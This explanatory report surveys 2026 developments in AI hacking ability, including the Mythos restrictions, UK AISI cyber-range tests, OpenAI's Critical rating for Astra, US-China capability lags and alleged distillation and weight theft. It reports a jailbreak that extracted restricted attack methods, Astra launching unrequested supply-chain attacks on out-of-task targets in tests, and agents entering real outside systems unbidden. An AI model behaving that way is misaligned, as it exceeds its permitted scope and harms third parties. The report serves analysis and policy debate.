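On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, even those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said that complying would require suspending access for every customer. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that critics said the controls amounted to mandatory licensing of AI, which a recent White House executive order had explicitly barred. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s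 Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "baffling" because it cut off close allies, many of whom were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems.

The order followed a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. IBTimes UK cites a Fortune report that Amazon researchers had induced a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods, and that Amazon's chief executive took the matter to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon's cloud division was a launch partner in Glasswing, so a customer got more out of the model than the supplier intended, without needing to steal a password or a file.

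Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak mattered. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It added that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic wanted the order lifted and the experts objected to losing a tool for defence, so both had reasons to play the capability down. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what it could do. That doesn't contradict the June statement, which concerned only the ability shown in one report, but neither position is a disinterested estimate of what the model can do.

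Accounts of who lost access also differ. Anthropic said it had disabled the two models for all customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) cites the New York Times for the claim that the NSA lost access to Mythos. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) limits the loss in its headline to parts of the agency and to Mythos 5. The IBTimes UK headline claims that 200 firms quietly kept their access, but the line below it says the shutdown stripped that access overnight. The article's text says that some American partners kept the preview version. These accounts are consistent if the order stopped the two June models and some users still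 had the April model.

The episode is the best public evidence about what the NSA holds. The loss suggests that the affected parts of the NSA could use the model but had no copy of it, though an agency with a copy might also stop using it if its government told it to. Anthropic was releasing models in the family again by September. 9to5Mac reported the launch of Fable 5.1 on September 1.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

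The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most informative tests of Mythos. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks for rehearsing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, this takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The attacker must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords or other credentials, move from one machine to the next, and work out how unfamiliar programs function.

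In the original evaluation, the model ran in a simple agent framework that alternates between reasoning and action. It could use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking software, and some others. The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. No model can process that much text at once, so the framework condensed earlier work as it went.

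Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model's weights), which succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that later versions of one model can change AISI's estimates as much as a new release can. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore refers to checkpoints of different ability, and a report that somebody has Mythos may not specify which one.

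The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and the earlier one in three, which is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this makes the improvement more believable.

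Small gains in reliability at each step also have a large effect over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

By the same arithmetic, a model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would finish about 12% if defenders had just a 5% chance of catching it at each step. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, which the existing ones lacked. A model can also retry a range after repeated failures, whereas a clumsy first attempt on a real bank might lead the bank to change its passwords. The designers of a range make sure that a route to the data exists,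 but some real networks may have no such route, or one that requires deceiving someone.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* took the April results to mean that Mythos can't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The results don't support that conclusion, because the test range had no active defences and so couldn't show whether Mythos would succeed or fail against them. The tests do show that Mythos can, at least sometimes, complete a long attack on a poorly defended network.

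Such an attack would not be very expensive for someone with access. IBTimes UK reports that Mythos costs Glasswing partners $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens would therefore cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts. If six in ten attempts succeed, each completed attack would cost roughly $4,000 to $21,000. Anthropic's control over who gets an account is a much bigger obstacle than the cost.

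AISI's results deserve more trust than a developer's own because AISI has no model to sell and published the failures along with the successes. However, it relies on developers for access, and anyone repeating the tests would need both the model and the range.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its own models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with tools but without human help, it can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The level below, "High", covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which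 decides.

OpenAI's standard of proof for classifying its models varied over 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September, around the time of its post *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at that level. A reader who sees only the word "Critical" may not know whether it reflects demonstrated capability or a lack of evidence to rule that capability out.

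Outsiders can do little to check the rating. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full abilities to a small group of testers. Testing directly whether Astra meets the definition would require attacking hardened critical systems or faithful copies of them. OpenAI could benefit from a dramatic rating, since it also advertises Astra as the best model for cybersecurity. But the rating also has drawbacks for OpenAI. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and the June order had shown that Washington might cut off a model it considered dangerous. Since OpenAI accepted these drawbacks, it probably believes its rating, though it could still be wrong.

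Some independent evidence supports this. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim by tampering with software the victim trusts. Nobody had asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. Because the 29.2% counts only unrequested attacks, it is a minimum for how often Astra could have succeeded if told to try.

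Anthropic's declarations use different thresholds. In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Here too, the developer set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided whether its model had crossed it. Because the thresholds differ, one company's "Critical" rating can't be compared directly with another's finding of "not crossed".

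In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' real systems during tests without being told to. The incidents showed that the agents could do this outside a simulation, although no one had intended it.

### Mythos and the NSA

The most serious claim about deliberate use is that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, as the Financial Times reported in early June. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and guide its use. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder says the delivery to the NSA was exempt from the resulting ban.

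According to TechSpot's summary of the report, it is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations or whether the NSA has used Mythos in any. One person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that the model *would be* useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The Decoder's headline, however, described the model as "reportedly powering" operations against the two countries. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

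If the report is right, the engineers' presence suggests that the NSA was building Mythos into its working systems. "Offensive operations" could equally mean an intrusion in Tehran or a search for flaws that an operator might exploit next year. No public evidence from victims, malicious code or server logs links Mythos to an NSA attack, but this tells us little because an agency that succeeded would try to leave no such evidence.

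A second claim, that Mythos had broken into the NSA, spread much further in June 2026. It began with a remark by Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The frightening example supported Warner's argument for mandatory testing of advanced models before release.

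The Economist then quoted the remark in an article by its defence editor, Shashank Joshi. According to Straight Arrow, social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach" over the weekend of 20 and 21 June. Joshi wrote on X that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, since the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. He regretted not adding caveats. Two days later, Newsweek's *Why the AI Nightmare Is a Dream Come True* (2026) reported that Mythos had penetrated some of the NSA's most secure networks "in certain contexts". This version is more cautious about the extent of the break-in, but it says the networks were the NSA's, whereas Warner had said only "our classified systems".

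On 23 June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Warner and the official agree that there was an authorised test and that Mythos found flaws quickly. They differ on whether it got in. Warner is a named witness and well placed to hear such things, but he was repeating a private conversation. The official may have known more or less than Rudd, and readers can't tell which. The official also didn't deny that Mythos eventually exploited the flaws. Finding flaws takes less skill than exploiting them to reach protected material, and a general's spoken summary could easily blur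 the two.

The evidence therefore supports a success in a test, but the extent of that success is uncertain, and it is not known how much the people and tools around the model contributed. The number of articles adds little to this evidence, because everything published before 23 June rests on one sentence by Warner, and only the official's account has added anything substantial since.

### A Chinese minister and an American expert

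In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote this in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen described a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against it.

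Chen's ministry hunts foreign spies, so he might know if China had detected an attack with Mythos. An accusation would embarrass Washington but could also reveal how China had caught the intruders, so he might not make one. His silence is therefore only weak evidence that China had not detected an attack, and weaker evidence that none took place. Everything he wrote about the two models' abilities could have come from public reports. He did not name Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing less than two weeks before Martin's article.

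The article had purposes besides warning about hackers. Chen's first concern was that AI threatens political and ideological security. He also criticised foreign export controls and closed models, and presented China as an open alternative. He did not discuss China's own use of AI in hacking. The article shows that a senior Chinese official considered the American models worth naming as a threat.

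In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could transform hacking within months. By mid-September reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but Martin notes that nobody had observed a proportionate rise in attacks. This could mean that defenders with early access were doing most of the searching, or that attackers were finding flaws and saving them.

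In response to the June warning, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He was speaking as an outsider and did not claim to have seen such a model.

A Chinese developer or ministry could have a stronger model than public rankings show, because the rankings leave out unreleased models. But the same argument applies to any country with enough chips and engineers, and no ordinary observation could refute it. The lag of public Chinese models behind American ones gives a starting estimate, and a secret model would have to beat that trend with the chips available in China. An attack that no public model could have carried out, or a sudden release far above the earlier trend, could change the estimate. Stamos's remark is a good reason not to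 assume that America is ahead, but it barely changes the probability that China has such a model.

Axios set his comment beside a different kind of claim, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Sakana says its Fugu Ultra system reaches the level of Mythos by switching between publicly available models, some from American developers. It advertises this as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Sakana can switch to another supplier if one cuts it off, but it still depends on access to other companies' models and would be in trouble if Washington restricted all the American ones at once. The claim to match Mythos is the company's own, and good results in other kinds of work would not show that Fugu Ultra matches Mythos at hacking.

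### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies backed in a joint statement the government's call to upgrade encryption standards. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) calls the joint statement rare. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later.

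Anyone can check that the agency and the companies made these statements, but the warning did not include the details needed to check the discoveries themselves: which systems they affect, how badly, and whether a model, a person, or both together found them.

The NSA's phrase "impact the security" could describe a discovery that weakens a cipher without making it practical to break, or one that lets an attacker read old messages immediately. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher needs 2¹²⁸ operations and a discovery reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack is now about 270 million times easier, but a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need some 40,000 years to complete it. Cryptographers would call this a serious weakness and start looking for a replacement, even though nobody could use it to read a message.

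A company with a complete break of a cryptographic system could prove it without revealing the method. Many such systems rely on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a much larger number. For 3,233, the primes are 53 and 61, which a person can find by hand. For the numbers of more than 600 digits in common use, no publicly known method works in a reasonable time on existing computers. Anyone can check an answer, however, by multiplying the two primes. Outside cryptographers could therefore choose a number, and the company could publish its factors. The company could not demonstrate a partial weakness this way, so outsiders would need to see the mathematics.

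There are good reasons to take the warning seriously in the meantime. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may lose some of its own sources by publicly calling for weak encryption to be replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and they would be unlikely to support a warning that their researchers thought baseless. But their support for better encryption doesn't establish that each had examined the other's discoveries. Intelligence agencies have also warned for years that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic to read once quantum computers can break the encryption, so that part of the warning would make sense without any discovery by AI.

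If the danger is real, we would also expect secrecy, because publishing the details before people have upgraded could help attackers. But secrecy would protect an exaggerated claim from scrutiny just as well. Once the new standards are in place, the companies will have much less reason to withhold the mathematics, and cryptographers will be able to judge how much the discoveries weakened the old systems.

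## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Most leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Z.AI, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can test the models for as long as they like. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of Mythos and Astra, so most outsiders rely on what a few approved testers report.

It is harder to find out how these companies made their models, because the weights do not show which chips were used, how much the training cost or where the data came from. The evidence comes from the developers' own papers, American companies' customer records, leaked remarks and officials in Washington.

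### Measuring the lag

The lag between American and Chinese models is the time between the first American model to reach a level of performance and the first Chinese model to reach it. To calculate it, researchers give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into a score. They then compare a Chinese model's release date with that of the first American model to score at least as high.

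On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives 163 for Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 158 for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. The American frontier rose 13 points in about ten months. If it rose evenly, it passed 158 in February, five months before Kimi K3's release. But frontiers rise in jumps, and if one American release in April had carried the frontier past 158, the lag would be only three months.

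Published estimates vary even more than that. Epoch AI has one for open models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports one by the UK's AISI, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives one by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours uses an average over dozens of tests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) gives the widest range, in a report that appeared in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

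| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models with the best models of any kind | About 4 months |
| AISI, via NDTV | Open models with closed ones on hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese with American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| CAISI, part of NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine tests | About 8 months |
| CNAS, via Huxiu | Chinese with American AI in general | 3–12 months |

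Some of the differences come from the groups compared. "Open" and "Chinese" overlap heavily, but some American companies publish weights and some Chinese ones keep models private. The choice of tasks also matters. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* reports that AISI tested single tasks, such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, and longer attacks that a model had to carry out alone. AISI had estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so on its measure Chinese developers are catching up.

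Estimates of the gap also depend on when they are made. A lag grows by a month every month until the slower group releases something better, then drops suddenly. By SCSP's rough reading of Epoch's chart, the Chinese frontier was 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points behind in November 2025. The same chart could have been used to claim in January that China had caught up and in November that it was falling back.

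### CAISI's tests and their critics

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called Moonshot's model the most capable yet from China but still behind the leading American models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

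CAISI does not simply average the results of its nine tests. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On a scale like CAISI's, the chance that a model solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)),

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian summary of the results, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

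The gap was much smaller on some tests than on others. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of doctoral-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, it scored 74% against 81% for GPT-5.5. On the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, it scored about 32% against 71%. According to takoekino.pro, two of the nine tests are private, and the gap is largest on those two.

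Developers cannot train on private test questions, even by accident, whereas the answers to public tests spread across the internet. Critics object that nobody else can repeat a private test. A model that had seen some of the public answers would produce this pattern of results, but so would a model that was worse at hacking. Only another tester with its own private questions could determine which explanation is correct.

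DeepSeek claimed that V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI placed it nearer GPT-5, which was eight months older, and said that the gap between the US and China was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes that trend, citing an independent index by Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed fairly constant, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. Critics also found CAISI's price comparison convenient, because it excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive than DeepSeek's, leaving only GPT-5.4 mini. But DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, so the comparison did not favor the American model.

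Kimi K3 beat leading American models at front-end coding but scored far below top American models on cyberattack ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the visible part of websites, on Arena, a service that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, AISI and CAISI published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working exploit. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%. Users' votes on web pages don't measure hacking skill, so the Axios headline claimed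 far more than the Arena ranking could support.

### Models that nobody has published

A published model shows only the minimum its developer has, and DeepSeek may have an unreleased model better than V4 Pro. American companies also hold models back, so secrecy does not always make China look further behind than it is. If a Chinese company publishes a model three months after finishing it, and an American company published a comparable model one month after finishing it, the real lag between the finished models is two months shorter than the lag between their publication dates. If the American company waited longer than the Chinese one, the real lag is longer than the published one.

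The supply of chips limits how good a hidden model is likely to be. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* adds that he called the shortage "basically unsolvable" for now and expected it to last at least three years. The admission is more believable because founders have a reason to sound confident in front of investors, although it also gave him an excuse for being behind. It is good evidence that DeepSeek had no large secret advantage over the American companies, but weaker evidence about Alibaba or ByteDance, which have more money and rent more computers abroad.

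### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 partly because of a claim that it had trained a model for about $6 million. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. The number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it had released the month before. The company had used 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

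2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips at once, so the training took about 57 days. It wrote in the same report that the cost figure covered only the official training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the additional training that turned V3 into R1, the model that caused the alarm. It prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for exactly as long as it needed them. Buying 2,048 chips at an assumed but plausible price of $30,000 each would cost more than $60 million.

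DeepSeek's figure was therefore a reasonable estimate of one part of the cost, and DeepSeek labelled it as such. The error was comparing it with American companies' total spending.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI raised another objection in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They called the figure misleading because it ignores the "true cost" of data that DeepSeek took from American models. The models' answers would not have been expensive to buy. Even at $125 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for Mythos's output, a billion tokens would cost $125,000. American companies had paid the much larger cost of building the models.

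### Smuggled, rented and legal chips

V3's technical report identifies the chip as the H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export limits. DeepSeek could have bought its supply legally before the United States banned sales of the chip to China in October 2023. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large volumes of the more powerful H100, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell to China. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

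Neither statement is conclusive. The official may have seen good intelligence but showed none of it. Nvidia knows whom it sold to but may not know where a reseller sent the goods. It also wants Washington to let it sell more to China.

More recently, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Smuggling the chips would break American export rules and give Moonshot possession of them, whereas renting them abroad may be legal, but the data centre's owner could end the arrangement. A company that rents chips can still keep the model it trains on them. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly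 home with a finished model.

Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get American computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the limits. Smuggling also occurs. In one case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with labels from an invented brand, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. This is strong evidence of a black market, but it does not show which company trained which model on the chips.

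### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers often use it on their own models, to make a small one that costs less to run. A company that wants to distil a competitor's model would go through roughly these steps:

1. It obtains access to the teacher. If the supplier blocks Chinese customers, the company can go through a "transfer station", a middleman that forwards its questions under other accounts and hides where they came from.
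2. It writes questions on the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty programs, and varies them by the thousand.
3. It records the answers, together with any reasoning that the teacher displays.
4. It discards bad answers. For programming, it can run the code and keep only what works.
5. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, tests it, and asks more questions where it is still weak.

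In the fifth step, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of −ln *p* over all the words in the teacher's answer, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to each word. A word with a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the total. Once training has raised the probability to 60%, the word adds only 0.51. A developer that owns both models can also copy the probabilities the teacher assigned to the words it did not choose, which are much more informative. An outside customer usually sees only the text, and many suppliers hide most of the reasoning, so the agencies' advisory lists extracting the reasoning among the advanced tactics.

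Training on a fairly small set of good answers can improve a model a lot. According to its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 selected examples, mostly written with R1's help, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. But a model trained this way learns only from the answers it is given, so if the model that wrote them refuses to write exploits, there are few exploits to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the claim that Moonshot distilled American models. The results fit that claim, though Moonshot may also have put little effort into the model's hacking ability.

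### The accusation against six companies

American companies have complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025. The White House took up the complaint in an April 2026 memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo, as quoted by Lawfare, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaks. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published their joint advisory, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

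The agencies list which American models each company allegedly used, and often for what purpose. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software work and tried to make the tool identify itself as a MiniMax product. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs that the agencies tell suppliers to look for, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once. Suppliers can look for these signs in their own logs, but outsiders can't use them to check the accusation, since a busy software company might also use Claude all night.

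In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies present no account records, messages or samples of training data. They cite only DeepSeek's report on V3, for the cost figure. The agencies may well have such evidence, because American companies can see the traffic and the NSA can intercept communications, but readers cannot verify the claims from these passages.

The lists also contain oddities that anyone can check. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is even newer. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model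 that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and disabled it for a time after the order of 12 June, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most before launching Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot could have used the data in the last stage of training, but is unlikely to have used it as the foundation of the model.

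These problems don't justify rejecting the whole accusation. Anthropic has published its own counts, which SCSP collects and labels as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to Alibaba, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over about six weeks in 2026. It attributes another 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. 80,000 Hours, also citing Anthropic, gives a much higher figure for Alibaba of 151 million messages in three months. The two Alibaba figures may cover different periods or count different things.

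Anthropic can count requests to its own service, but it can less easily show who sent them through a middleman or what the recipients did with the answers. SCSP notes that using a transfer station does not prove that a customer is distilling. Anthropic also benefits if Washington restricts its Chinese competitors. If the agencies relied on Anthropic's records, their advisory partly repeats its claim and is therefore a weaker second source.

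The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale indicates how much text the companies collected, but not how much worse their models would have been without it. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without.

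They also say that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but give no reason in the passages that make this claim. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55–80%. The claim is also weak, because officials can know about a practice without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results. The Chinese government watches its technology companies closely, and American newspapers had been writing about distillation for more than a year, so it would be surprising if nobody in the government knew.

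Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". China's foreign ministry had already called the April memo "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*, which cites Ars Technica. Neither reply addressed particular models or accounts. The advisory appeared a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and both governments had reasons to address a domestic audience.

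Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that the US company xAI, which he owns, had also used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. His admission is better evidence than anything public about the six Chinese companies, because he was testifying against his own interest.

### How much distillation explains

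80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind the United States based on computing power alone, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much. The measured lag is half that. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures are consistent if each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, or 13 months, and four times as much is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

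However, attributing the whole 6.5 months to distillation leaves nothing for better engineering, and DeepSeek is known for getting more out of fewer chips. It has published many of its methods, and other developers have adopted some of them. Engineering probably deserves some of the credit given to distillation. Transformer, which favours tighter controls on chips, admits that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. SCSP makes the same point about the converging scores on Epoch's index, and acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real progress. There seems to be good evidence that distillation happens at scale, but its contribution to any particular model is still a guess.

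### Stealing the weights

A company that distils Claude gets a different model trained to imitate some of Claude's answers, not Claude's weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that are blocked in the public version, and Anthropic could not revoke the thief's access.

The file containing a model's weights is large, which gives defenders a chance to stop a theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 44 hours to send that out of the building, and a company that limits outgoing traffic could make this take months. RAND (2024), an American research institute, recommended such protections, along with keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and running programmes to catch disloyal employees. It found that none of its main recommendations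 were in wide use at the time. It also described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The most important operations of the most capable states |

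A company at level 3 should be able to keep out a criminal gang but should expect a determined intelligence agency to get in. In RAND's example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the strongest states would have more than an 80% chance.

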